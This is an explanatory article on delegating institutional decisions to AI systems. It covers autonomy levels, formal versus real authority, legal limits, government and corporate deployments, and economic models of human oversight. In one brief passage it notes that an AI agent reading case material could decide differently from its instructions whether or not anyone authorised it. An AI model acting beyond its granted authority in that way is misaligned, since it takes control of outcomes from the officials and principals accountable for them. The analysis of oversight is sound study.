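# Delegating institutional decisions to AI systems

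## What it means to give an AI system authority over a decision

An institution delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets software settle a matter that an official or employee used to settle. The practice is older than the current generation of AI. In 2001, Australia's Parliament allowed the head of the social security department to "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions" (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*). Companies also delegate decisions, such as those in insurance, lending and hiring (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *De-Risking Automated Decisions*).

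Decision authority is the power to settle a matter so that the institution acts on the result. A clerk who calculates what someone owes has this authority if the office bills that amount, but a consultant whose report is never acted on does not. Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority over how to settle it. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf that party acts.

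In a hypothetical case, a benefits office has to decide whether it overpaid a claimant who works irregular shifts. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. For one fortnight in March she reported earning $100, but her employer's payroll record shows $350. If the record is right, the office overpaid her by $100, and she may have to pay it back. The principal is the department, and ultimately the legislature that wrote the benefit rules.

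### The stages of a decision

The office first establishes what the recipient reported, what her employer recorded, and which dates the wages cover. Someone uses these facts to recommend an action, such as recovering a $100 overpayment. Someone then decides whether to adopt the recommendation. The office carries out the decision by sending a notice and reducing later payments. If she objects, a reviewer looks at the case again.

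Engineers who study how people work with machines divide the work in nearly the same way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A public office also needs a review stage, which is not on the paper's list, because people can challenge the office's decisions.

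Software can settle a case well before the stage called the decision. Once a data match has returned a figure of $350 and nobody questions it, the rest is arithmetic. This makes official descriptions of automation hard to interpret. The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), reports that Britain's benefits department denies making any automated decisions and says it automates only rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE also found that this automation led, in many cases, to significant errors in the decisions, which is compatible with the department's claim. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, avoids this difficulty by defining automated decision making broadly. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) covers data matching, summaries and recommendations as well as decisions that a computer makes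 outright.

Discretion is the room a decision-maker has to choose within the rules, and some stages leave more of it than others. *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report by the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government in New South Wales, calls a function discretionary where there is no one right outcome. Whether the claimant earned more than $150 is a question of fact, but two careful officers could disagree about whether she made a reasonable effort to report her wages, or whether the office should waive the debt because she is about to lose her flat.

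### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules. A programmer writes the benefit formula into code, and the program computes the same amount, such as $100, for every claimant with the same figures. The people who turned the statute into code have already made the choices, such as which payroll field counts as "earnings" and how to treat a payslip that covers parts of two fortnights. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?*, NSW Ombudsman Paul Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in automated government. An error in a rule also affects every case in which the program applies it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged people's income over time and treated the result as evidence of debt.

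A statistical risk score works differently. Caetano and colleagues describe the steps for a bank loan, and much the same steps apply here. Developers take past files in which investigators did or did not find an overpayment, and a machine-learning algorithm finds the patterns that went with each result and produces a model. Given a new file, the model produces a probability, perhaps 0.8 for this claimant. That number estimates how often files resembling hers turned out to contain an overpayment. It is not a finding about her wages in March, and it does not lead to a decision until the office attaches a consequence to it, usually with a cut-off, such as opening an investigation for any score above 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 changes the outcome for many claimants without anyone opening a file. Whoever sets it must balance wrongly suspecting people against missing overpayments. Even using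 a score only to pick whom to investigate delegates something substantial. OPC gives the choice to start an investigation as an example of a decision that calls for judgement.

The newest kind is the AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out actions with tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as a compound software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions there. The model is now typically a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary prose. In the benefits office, an AI agent could open the file, notice that the payslip covers three weeks, email the employer, read the claimant's letter about her hospital stay, then draft the notice and send it. Nobody sets that sequence beforehand, so the system decides what to look for, whom to ask and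 when it has enough information, as well as the result.

In 2022 Caetano and colleagues made a common observation about automation, that an organisation loses all discretion towards its customers when an AI system replaces front-line staff. That is a fair description of a score with a cut-off, but it fits an AI agent less well, since an agent that can read the letter about the hospital can also decide differently because of it. It can do this whether or not anyone has authorised it to.

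### From advice to full automation

The kind of system does not determine how much authority it has. An office can use a sophisticated AI agent purely as an adviser, or let a ten-line formula issue debts unattended. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement, and developers can choose a low level for a very capable system. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends on the system's tools. A program that runs unattended but can only do sums has high autonomy and little agency, while one that can alter payments but asks its user first has low autonomy and more agency.

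Scales of this sort have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. It then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the person. Applied to the benefits office, they look like this:

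| Role of the officer | What happens to the overpayment case |
|---|---|
| Operator | She runs the inquiry and calls on the software for a record or a summary when she wants one. |
| Collaborator | They divide the work. The software matches wage records while she rings the employer, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| Consultant | The software runs the inquiry and asks for her views on doubtful points. She can request changes but may be unable to edit its work herself. |
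| Approver | The software goes through to the end, stopping only when it is stuck or when it reaches an action that needs her signature. |
| Observer | The software sends the notice. She can read the log and switch the whole system off, but she cannot change this case. |

Terms vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents this scale alongside one by Morris and colleagues that names levels after the AI's role. In that scale, "consultant" is a fairly low level, at which the AI helps only when a person calls on it. In the table above, the consultant is the human, and the software does most of the work.

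Many institutions promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or can change each decision before it takes effect. In the benefits office, an approver must sign every notice. She can also override the system by departing from what it recommended or chose. Feng and colleagues list the weak points of the approver's role as open design questions. People who have disengaged may approve without care, and a system that asks only about consequential actions may not reliably identify which actions are consequential.

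### Formal and real authority

Suppose the officer approves 200 recommendations a day. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has two minutes and 24 seconds for each. Opening the payroll record and comparing dates might take five minutes, and calling the employer might take longer. So although she has the right to reject any recommendation, she mostly has no way of knowing which ones she should reject.

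*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) supplied the standard terms for two kinds of authority over a decision. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, as set out in a law, contract or job description. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever signs. The theory is about people. For example, top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and a president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. When a subordinate knows much more than a superior, the subordinate can hold real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. The superior approves the subordinate's proposal because an alternative she chose herself might well be worse. Overload has the same effect, since a person responsible for too many matters cannot learn enough about any of them.

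The officer is the department's subordinate, but in relation to the software she has the superior's role in this account. She keeps formal authority over all 200 cases but has real authority only over the few she manages to look into. Signing the rest may be the most sensible thing she can do given what she knows after two minutes, so it need not be a sign of laziness.

More time might not be enough to restore her control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even people who have plenty of time. The NSW Ombudsman cites a review of immigration detention cases in which staff tended to trust what the computer showed them even when other sources contradicted it. According to the same report, even officers who don't overtrust the system have a reason to defer to it, because they will probably be blamed personally if they overrule it wrongly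 but not if they accept a wrong output. The Ombudsman bases these observations on casework and argument, so they don't measure how common or strong the effects are.

Which kind of authority an officer has depends on whether she would catch a bad recommendation, not on how often she agrees with the software. An officer who signs 98 per cent of recommendations may have checked every one and found them sound. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's account, an informed superior who picks her own preferred option may choose the one her subordinate proposed. The NSW Ombudsman suggests looking at the officer's working conditions: whether she has enough time and takes it, can see the source material, understands roughly how the system reaches its outputs, and can reject one with her managers' support. It also asks whether officers reject outputs in practice.

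Some of the control an official loses passes to other people rather than to a machine. Much of it goes to whoever wrote the code if the system applies fixed rules, or to whoever chose the training data and the cut-off if it produces a risk score. Sometimes these people work for an outside supplier, which particularly worries the NSW Ombudsman because contractors may in effect make public policy choices without the agency learning that there was a choice to make. With an AI agent, it is harder to identify a person who settled the outcome, since the system works out many of the steps while handling the case.

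### Why software is not a delegate in law

Lawyers use "delegation" more narrowly. When a parliament creates a power, it gives it to a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation, and that person can formally delegate the power only to another legal person. The NSW Ombudsman reads the law as not allowing anyone to grant or delegate a statutory function to a machine. Caetano and colleagues write of organisations delegating decisions to algorithms, but say they do not mean this in the legal sense, because algorithms are not legal subjects.

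Part of the reason lies in accountability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The claimant can ask the department why she owes $100, and a tribunal can set the debt aside. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that such arrangements work on officials because officials respond to penalties. They value their rank and their income, and they do not want to go to jail. Schmitz and Bryson therefore treat an AI system as part of a bureaucracy's structure, comparable to its procedures, and leave responsibility with the people around it. (Others suspect that a "responsibility gap" remains, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly answer for it.)

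Under what Commonwealth lawyers call the Carltona principle, an official who holds a statutory power need not carry out every step personally, and the NSW Ombudsman thinks this reasoning could extend to some uses of software. It would not extend to cases where the official no longer controls the outcome.

A legislature can pass a statute that lets a computer make a decision outright and attributes the result to a person. OPC advises that Australian bills of this kind must expressly authorise the computer's role and identify, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The usual wording treats the computer's decision as that person's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 also lets computers make benefit decisions, and *Good decision making*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, notes that the Act presumes that humans are responsible for running them. Such laws deliberately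 separate formal authority from real authority, so a department head can legally be the maker of a million decisions without having seen any of them.

Without such a statute, a signature may not be enough. Australian federal judges have overturned immigration decisions because the official decided too soon after receiving the papers to have read them. An officer with 200 files a day might have reason to worry about that, although the NSW Ombudsman adds that how much consideration a case needs depends on what is at stake. *The use of artificial intelligence or automated processes*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the 2018 Pintarich case. Most of the judges held that no decision existed, because the responsible official had not reviewed the supposed decision before it went out and so had never reached a conclusion in his or her own mind. The dissenting judge replied that the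 legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how departments now make decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, says the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretionary power personally. It advises agencies not to automate such powers until they have independent legal advice.

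## What institutions have handed over, and why

Evidence of how much authority institutions have given to software comes from official announcements, government inventories, surveys and usage logs. Announcements are good evidence of what leaders want and have ordered their staff to do, but much weaker evidence of what software now decides. Most public information about the largest plan to give software this authority comes from announcements.

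### The United Arab Emirates

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents, which it calls "agentic AI", within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he says the purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making" and that AI models can already run a series of actions without human intervention. If the government means this literally, it is delegating the authority to make decisions as well as paperwork.

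During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards and mastery of AI tools. These criteria do not include the accuracy of the resulting decisions, although the government also promises a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. A director who keeps staff in charge of a service because the software makes too many mistakes could therefore score worse than one who hands it over to AI early.

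Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs its taskforce. On 18 May the Cabinet divided up the work, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry or federal entity forms a team under its own minister or head. The team sets targets and picks the indicators for evaluating the change, so the people being assessed help choose how they are measured. Virgin Radio Dubai reported that in June each entity had to select at least one service or process to implement within 90 days. Two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, set themselves a higher target of 75 per cent and created awards for staff who build effective AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent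 deployment*.

It is hard to tell what would count as reaching 50 per cent, because sectors, services and operations cannot be added together. Federal entities offered 1,633 digital services in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Half of those would be about 817, but this count leaves out internal operations, which the target also covers.

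The target also does not specify how much authority a converted service must give to software. In the overpayment case, an AI agent might count whether it drafts a notice for an officer or sends the notice unattended. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that he thought 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, particularly simple ones with high volumes. He said fully autonomous decisions in complex areas still faced problems of trust, governance and accountability.

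By late 2026 the government had documented a lot of preparation and a few launches. On 12 May, Al Gergawi's team was still identifying requirements, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In September a ministerial council reviewed the first phase, which consisted of building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. Projects submitted by ministries would launch in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). At a national retreat, the government did launch four AI agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, Dubai Media Office reported.

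The Cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November, together with FedAI, a shared platform through which federal bodies can obtain and run AI agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which are to train 80,000 employees, cut the time needed to complete operations by at least half, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent. The last target needs a definition before anyone can test it, because a service that already gets 80 per cent of cases right cannot become 90 per cent more accurate, though it could make 90 per cent fewer errors. The government signed up nine technology companies for the training, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

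The government did not say in any of these announcements how many federal services it had converted or how many decisions AI agents had settled. The boldest claim of completion comes from Dubai, an emirate with its own government. Its electricity and water authority announced on 3 December 2026 that it had made all 21 of its services agentic, which took five months according to Emirates 24|7's *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months* (2026). But the utility can call a service agentic even if the software decides nothing important. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities.

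Officials have also described the human role in different ways. In May the aim was systems that made decisions independently. By August the federal official Huda Al Hashimi was saying "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In October Sky News Arabia (2026) reported on a "control tower" for tracking AI agents' decisions. A person who "leads" could approve every notice, or could set a goal and watch a dashboard. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the first person is an approver and the second is an observer, who cannot change the individual case.

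The plan also extends to the Cabinet, which on 2 September approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. These analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and recommend what to do. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, to keep work going and decide quickly. Ministers keep their formal authority, but an announcement cannot show how much real authority they keep.

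### Albania, the United States and the OECD

In formal terms, Albania has gone further than the Emirates. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI system that began as an assistant on the government's online services portal, to his cabinet to oversee public procurement. Reuters (2025), in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, reported that Rama promised to transfer decisions on tenders from the ministries to Diella and make tenders entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of human oversight or of how it would stop someone from manipulating the system.

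The title of minister exaggerates the legal change. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the formal authority. Diella's real authority depends on details such as who writes the criteria for a tender, who supplies the bids as data, and whether an official can reject the resulting ranking. An official might no longer be able to favour a bidder when scoring the bids, but could still try to do so when writing the criteria.

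US federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year, and the government publishes a consolidated inventory. In the December 2024 inventory, 37 agencies reported more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as a year earlier. They identified 227 of these as likely to affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for the inventories, changed the categories in April 2025. Under its memorandum M-25-21, a use is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person oversees that decision.

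Classifying an AI use as "high-impact" whether or not an official signs off on the decision is a sensible way to decide where safeguards apply, because an agency can't avoid them by adding a signature. But the label then covers both uses where an officer checks every file and uses where the officer checks none. A count of uses also gives a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as one that screens millions of claims, so the count can double without the delegated authority doubling.

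Nearly all member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). The paper is by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, whose members come from several governments and write in their own names. They see a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that pursue goals. They think these systems could be of real value to the public, but that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

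### Companies

A survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU enterprises with ten or more workers used some AI technology in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent the year before. This figure includes firms that only use AI to write advertisements, so it is at best an upper limit on the share of firms that delegate decisions to AI.

Financial regulators have asked a better question. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, surveyed banks, insurers and other firms, and three-quarters of those that replied were using AI. The regulators then asked how each use bore on decisions. Some 55 per cent of uses involved a degree of automated decision-making, and 24 per cent were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software could take a range of decisions itself but referred critical or ambiguous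 ones to a person. Only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These are firms' own descriptions, from before AI agents were common, and a use that a firm describes as having human oversight may have very little. Still, they suggest that in lending and insurance the usual arrangement was partial delegation. (In the United States, patients had already gone to court over insurers' use of software in denying claims.)

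Hiring is harder to measure, even where the law requires disclosure. New York City makes employers publish a yearly bias audit if they use a tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. These low counts could mean that few employers use such tools, or that many are breaking the law. But the law also lets each employer judge whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and an employer who says that recruiters make the final choice can conclude that the tool isn't covered. The number of published audits and notices therefore depends on employers' own opinions about who really decides.

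The retailer Walmart let a chatbot negotiate terms with some of its smaller suppliers. Staff decided beforehand which terms the company would accept, and the chatbot settled deals within those limits. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers in a pilot, against a target of 20 per cent. Walmart managers helped to write the article, so it is a company's account of its own success.

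### What usage logs show about AI agents

Surveys record what managers believe about their systems. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, McCain, Millar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026) instead studied two sets of logs, which record what people did. One set covered Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. The other held almost a million "tool calls" (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from customers who had built their own products on Anthropic's models.

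The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped. A typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Because this measures working time, a slow but simple job can look more autonomous than a quick and consequential one.

They also measured oversight. New users let the software work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the software more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An interruption is direct evidence that a person changed the course of the work, which the government records lack. The logs do not show whether people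 interrupted at the right moments.

In the customers' tool calls, about 80 per cent of actions seemed to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. These figures are estimates, because the researchers had a Claude model classify each call from its content, and a person can be "involved" without checking the action. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually undo a change. An official deciding whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to report her wages has no such test, so habits of oversight from software engineering may not carry over to decisions like that.

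### The reasons institutions give

In its April 2026 announcement, the Emirati government promised lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services, but it has not published savings to compare with these promises. Faster service is now the most specific promise, with a target of halving the time that operations take. The stated aims for the Cabinet's own system include continuity, since the AI advisers will work 24 hours a day.

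Backlogs give agencies a more pressing reason. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes how the US Social Security Administration, which had long queues of disability appeals, developed tools to help its adjudicators get through cases. The agency also wanted consistency, because the outcome of a claim varied a great deal depending on which judge heard it. One of its tools checks draft decisions for likely errors and inconsistencies. Consistency is an advantage only if the common standard is sound, as the averaging rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. Rama has a related reason for Diella, which is to take discretion away from officials who might take bribes.

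Governments compete with one another, as firms do. Sheikh Mohammed wants his government to be the first in the world to deploy AI agents on this scale. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that other Gulf states would probably feel compelled to match the Emirates. He also thought the hardest part would be redesigning workflows, policies and processes, which takes years. A government that wants to be first has a reason to skip some of this redesign.

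Many lower-level officials delegate because their superiors tell them to. A federal manager in the Emirates who had 90 days to choose a process and implement it with an AI agent could do so without first concluding that the agent would do it better. Such orders can make delegation spread faster than evidence about its results, particularly when the orders come with performance ratings.

The remaining reason, and the one that best explains the timing, is that models have become more capable. Sheikh Mohammed justified the plan by pointing to what AI models can do "today", including managing operations and carrying out a sequence of actions without human help. Institutions wanted to save money and clear queues long before 2026, but they did not have software that could read a letter, consult a database and then act on both.

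### Whether the person who signs changes anything

An approval rate doesn't show whether officers check each notice or sign it unread. Suppose the benefits office instead reports that officers changed 300 of the 10,000 notices its AI agent drafted last month. That would be only slightly more informative, because the changes could correct real mistakes, adjust wording, or introduce new errors.

To tell these cases apart, the office would have to record the software's recommendation before the officer sees it, what she looks at before deciding, and her decision. Someone else would then have to judge a sample of the cases without knowing what the software recommended or what the officer decided. Inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the officers catch would also help. Announcements, inventories and adoption surveys contain no such data. They can show that an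 institution uses a system and that a person formally approves its output, but not how much that person actually decides.

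## When economic theory favours letting AI decide

Economic theory predicts that how hard an officer works on her cases depends partly on who has the final say. A department choosing whether she or an AI system should decide therefore has to consider both their accuracy and how the choice will affect how much she finds out about her cases.

### Delegation between people

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a manager and a subordinate look for a good project, and each can spend effort learning what the projects are worth. They disagree somewhat about which is best. If the manager keeps formal authority, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed, so the subordinate's research matters only when she isn't, and he does less of it. If she gives him formal authority, he works harder but sometimes picks a project she likes less. A manager can therefore gain from being too busy to interfere.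 The theory also implies that she should keep the decisions she already knows most about, since she has little need of anyone's initiative there.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) considers when a manager should let a better-informed subordinate decide. Suppose an engineer likes slightly bigger projects than her manager does. If she only gives advice, she has a reason to exaggerate, he discounts what she says, and much of her knowledge is lost. If she decides, every project is a little too big but otherwise fits the facts. The manager does better by letting her decide, as long as he knows her bias and it is small compared with his uncertainty. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) points out that this result can fail when he doesn't know how far their interests conflict.

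Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This argument against keeping a human in the loop may not apply to software. A person who expects a veto has an incentive to propose whatever will pass. If a program makes the same recommendation whether or not anyone can reject it, the principal doesn't have this reason to drop the veto.

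A manager can also delegate but rule out some options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory game with three projects, where a worker knew which was best and a manager did not. In theory, the manager should delegate fully if their interests agree more than 70 per cent of the time, remove the most dangerous project if they agree 52 to 70 per cent of the time, and leave the worker no choice below that. As predicted, managers who delegated set tighter limits as interests diverged. But whether managers delegated or only asked for advice was not clearly related to how well interests agreed, perhaps because workers' advice was more honest than the theory predicts.

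### Adding an AI system

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory by giving the principal an AI system that does her research. Suppose the principal is a benefits department that would prefer to settle a case with a repayment plan, while the officer would rather waive the debt. Other ways of settling the case would do harm, so anyone who knows nothing about the options prefers to leave it alone, which is worth zero to everybody.

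The model has these quantities:

- E is the probability that the AI system finds the department's best option. Using the system costs nothing extra, and everyone knows E.
- e is the officer's effort, measured as the probability that she works out what the options are worth. It costs her g(e), which rises faster and faster as e grows.
- B is what the department gains from its favourite option, and b is what the officer gains from hers.
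- α (alpha) is the fraction of B that the department still gets from the officer's favourite option. β (beta) is the fraction of b that she still gets from the department's favourite. A value of 1 would mean that one side likes the other's choice as much as its own.

The department first announces who decides. The officer then chooses how much effort to make, and whoever lacks authority passes on what they found. If the decider has found nothing, they accept the other side's proposal.

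| | Officer decides | AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Department's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| Officer's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Officer's effort satisfies | (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) | (1 − E)b = g′(e) |

The main idea is in the last row, where g′(e) is the extra cost to the officer of a little more effort. She works until that cost equals what the effort brings in. When she has authority, finding her favourite option gives her b instead of the Eβb she could expect from the AI system's proposal, so a discovery is worth (1 − Eβ)b. When the AI system has authority, her discovery counts only if the system has found nothing, so it is worth (1 − E)b. Because β is at most 1, the second amount can't be larger. She therefore works less hard when the AI system decides, or, as Athey and colleagues put it, she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".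 Her effort also falls as E rises, whoever decides. None of this requires automation bias, because she judges the system's reliability correctly and responds sensibly to it.

### A worked example

Let α be 0.9, β 0.5, b 1 and B 100, and let effort cost e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is e, so she puts in 1 − 0.5E when she decides and 1 − E when the AI system decides. With no AI system, she puts in full effort and always finds her favourite option, and the department gets 90.

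| E | Effort if officer decides | Department gets | Effort if AI decides | Department gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.6 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 86 | 0.2 | 83.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 92.4 | 0.05 | 95.2 |

In the first row, an AI system that finds the best option 40 per cent of the time leaves the department 10 points worse off, even though the officer can ignore it. She now looks into only 80 per cent of cases, and in 12 per cent of cases neither she nor the system finds anything. If the system decides, the share of cases where neither finds anything doubles to 24 per cent. If she had kept up her full effort, letting the system decide would have given the department 94 points, so the drop to 72.4 comes entirely from her working less.

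The two arrangements break even at E = 0.875, above which the department should let the AI system decide if it is going to use one. But at that point each arrangement yields only 88.9, which is still less than 90. The system has to find the best option about 89 per cent of the time before the department gains from having it at all. (These thresholds follow directly from the payoffs. The working paper also gives a shortcut for cost functions of this type, but it appears to have the ratio of the two efforts upside down. As printed, it would favour AI authority even at E = 0.8, where the officer does better by 86 to 83.6.)

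A mediocre AI system can therefore be worse than none, but in this example the officer always finds the answer without one. Suppose she cares half as much about the outcome, so that b is 0.5. Without an AI system, she then finds the answer in only half of cases and the department gets 45. Adding the system with E = 0.4 and leaving her in charge raises that to 60. The system does harm in the original example because it displaces work she was doing well.

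The case for AI authority also depends on how much the department likes her choices. If α is 0.6 instead of 0.9, and b is back at 1, the department gets 61.6 if an AI system with E = 0.4 decides, 56 if she decides with the system in place, and 60 if there is no system. In general, the system should decide whenever E is at least α, because even her best effort is then worth no more to the department than the system's.

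### Four designs for the AI system

An organisation in this model chooses who decides and which AI system to use, and it may prefer a worse system to a better one. Athey and colleagues combine these two choices into four types of AI.

A replacement AI has authority and is so reliable that human effort hardly matters, so the organisation wants it to be as good as possible. With an augmentation AI, people keep authority. They want roughly what the organisation wants and don't reduce their effort much when the AI improves, so the organisation again wants a better AI. Katharine Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of software that ranks loan applications but doesn't make the lending decisions.

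An unreliable AI has authority, but the organisation deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be, so that people stay alert enough to help in the cases where it finds nothing. With an antagonistic AI, people stay in charge, but the AI makes proposals they particularly dislike, so that they work harder to avoid having to accept one. Miller describes a hiring manager who favours applicants who look like him. Unbiased software might provoke him into reading every application to make a case for his own favourites. That extra effort doesn't help an owner who wants to end the bias, but if the owner lets the software overrule the manager, he stops trying.

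The last two designs result as much from the model's narrow scope as from anything about AI. Athey and colleagues consider only who has authority, and set aside pay, job design and other ways to motivate people. A real department could reward officers for catching errors, including planted ones. That would be easier to defend to a claimant than software the department had deliberately made worse.

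### When staff choose what to delegate

In many offices, employees decide for themselves when to rely on AI software. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies this choice for AI that answers one question well and fails on another that looks similar. He compares the AI system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer correctly. Between them its answers are guesses, with more error in the middle of a long span. If the bridge alternates between spans of two and eight metres, the average span is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

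A benchmark that tests one question per span gives the five-metre answer, but staff experience the 6.8-metre one. In Gans's baseline case, where the pylons are placed at random, the average error staff face is twice what such a benchmark shows. An office that adopts software as soon as its benchmark error is tolerable therefore adopts too early, because blind reliance on the software breaks even only when the benchmark error is half the tolerable level.

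Effort makes this worse. Suppose the burden of doing a case herself equals a quarter of the value of a perfect answer. The officer will start delegating when the benchmark error falls to about 63 per cent of the tolerable level, though the office gains only once it falls to 50 per cent. Between those points she delegates too much for the office. She cares about errors as much as it does, but she also counts the effort she saves, which the office doesn't. Compulsory checking helps if the burden of checking is smaller than the harm from the bad answers it screens out. Gans concludes that checking is most valuable when the system is almost good enough, which makes sense if the office would stop using a much worse one.

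*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how carefully to check the AI system's work as well as whether to delegate. In its main numerical example, she succeeds at a task 75 per cent of the time and the system 65 per cent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so delegating without checking leaves her 1.4 worse off on average, before counting effort. If doing the task herself takes effort worth 3, she comes out 1.6 ahead by delegating. Her employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and gives her effort only 30 per cent of the weight she does, so her delegating leaves it 1.7 worse off.

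With the same stakes, a worker who is better at spotting errors, with the model's checking ability set at 1, finds it worthwhile to check hard enough to catch 56 per cent of the system's errors. Tasks then succeed 80 per cent of the time, more often than if she or the system worked alone. In the model, a worker's payoff also rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight change in her checking ability can make her switch from one to the other. An office could therefore see little change for months and then move rapidly to full delegation, without any change in its rules.

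Experiments are needed to measure how common such over-delegation is, since neither model shows this. But both models suggest that training people to resist automation bias may not be enough, because even unbiased workers would have reason to check too little.

### Who picks the options

When E = 0.8 in the worked example, the officer with formal authority finds nothing in 40 per cent of cases. The AI system has a proposal ready in most of these, so its choice goes through, and it has real authority, in 32 per cent of all cases. At E = 0.95, that share rises to 45 per cent.

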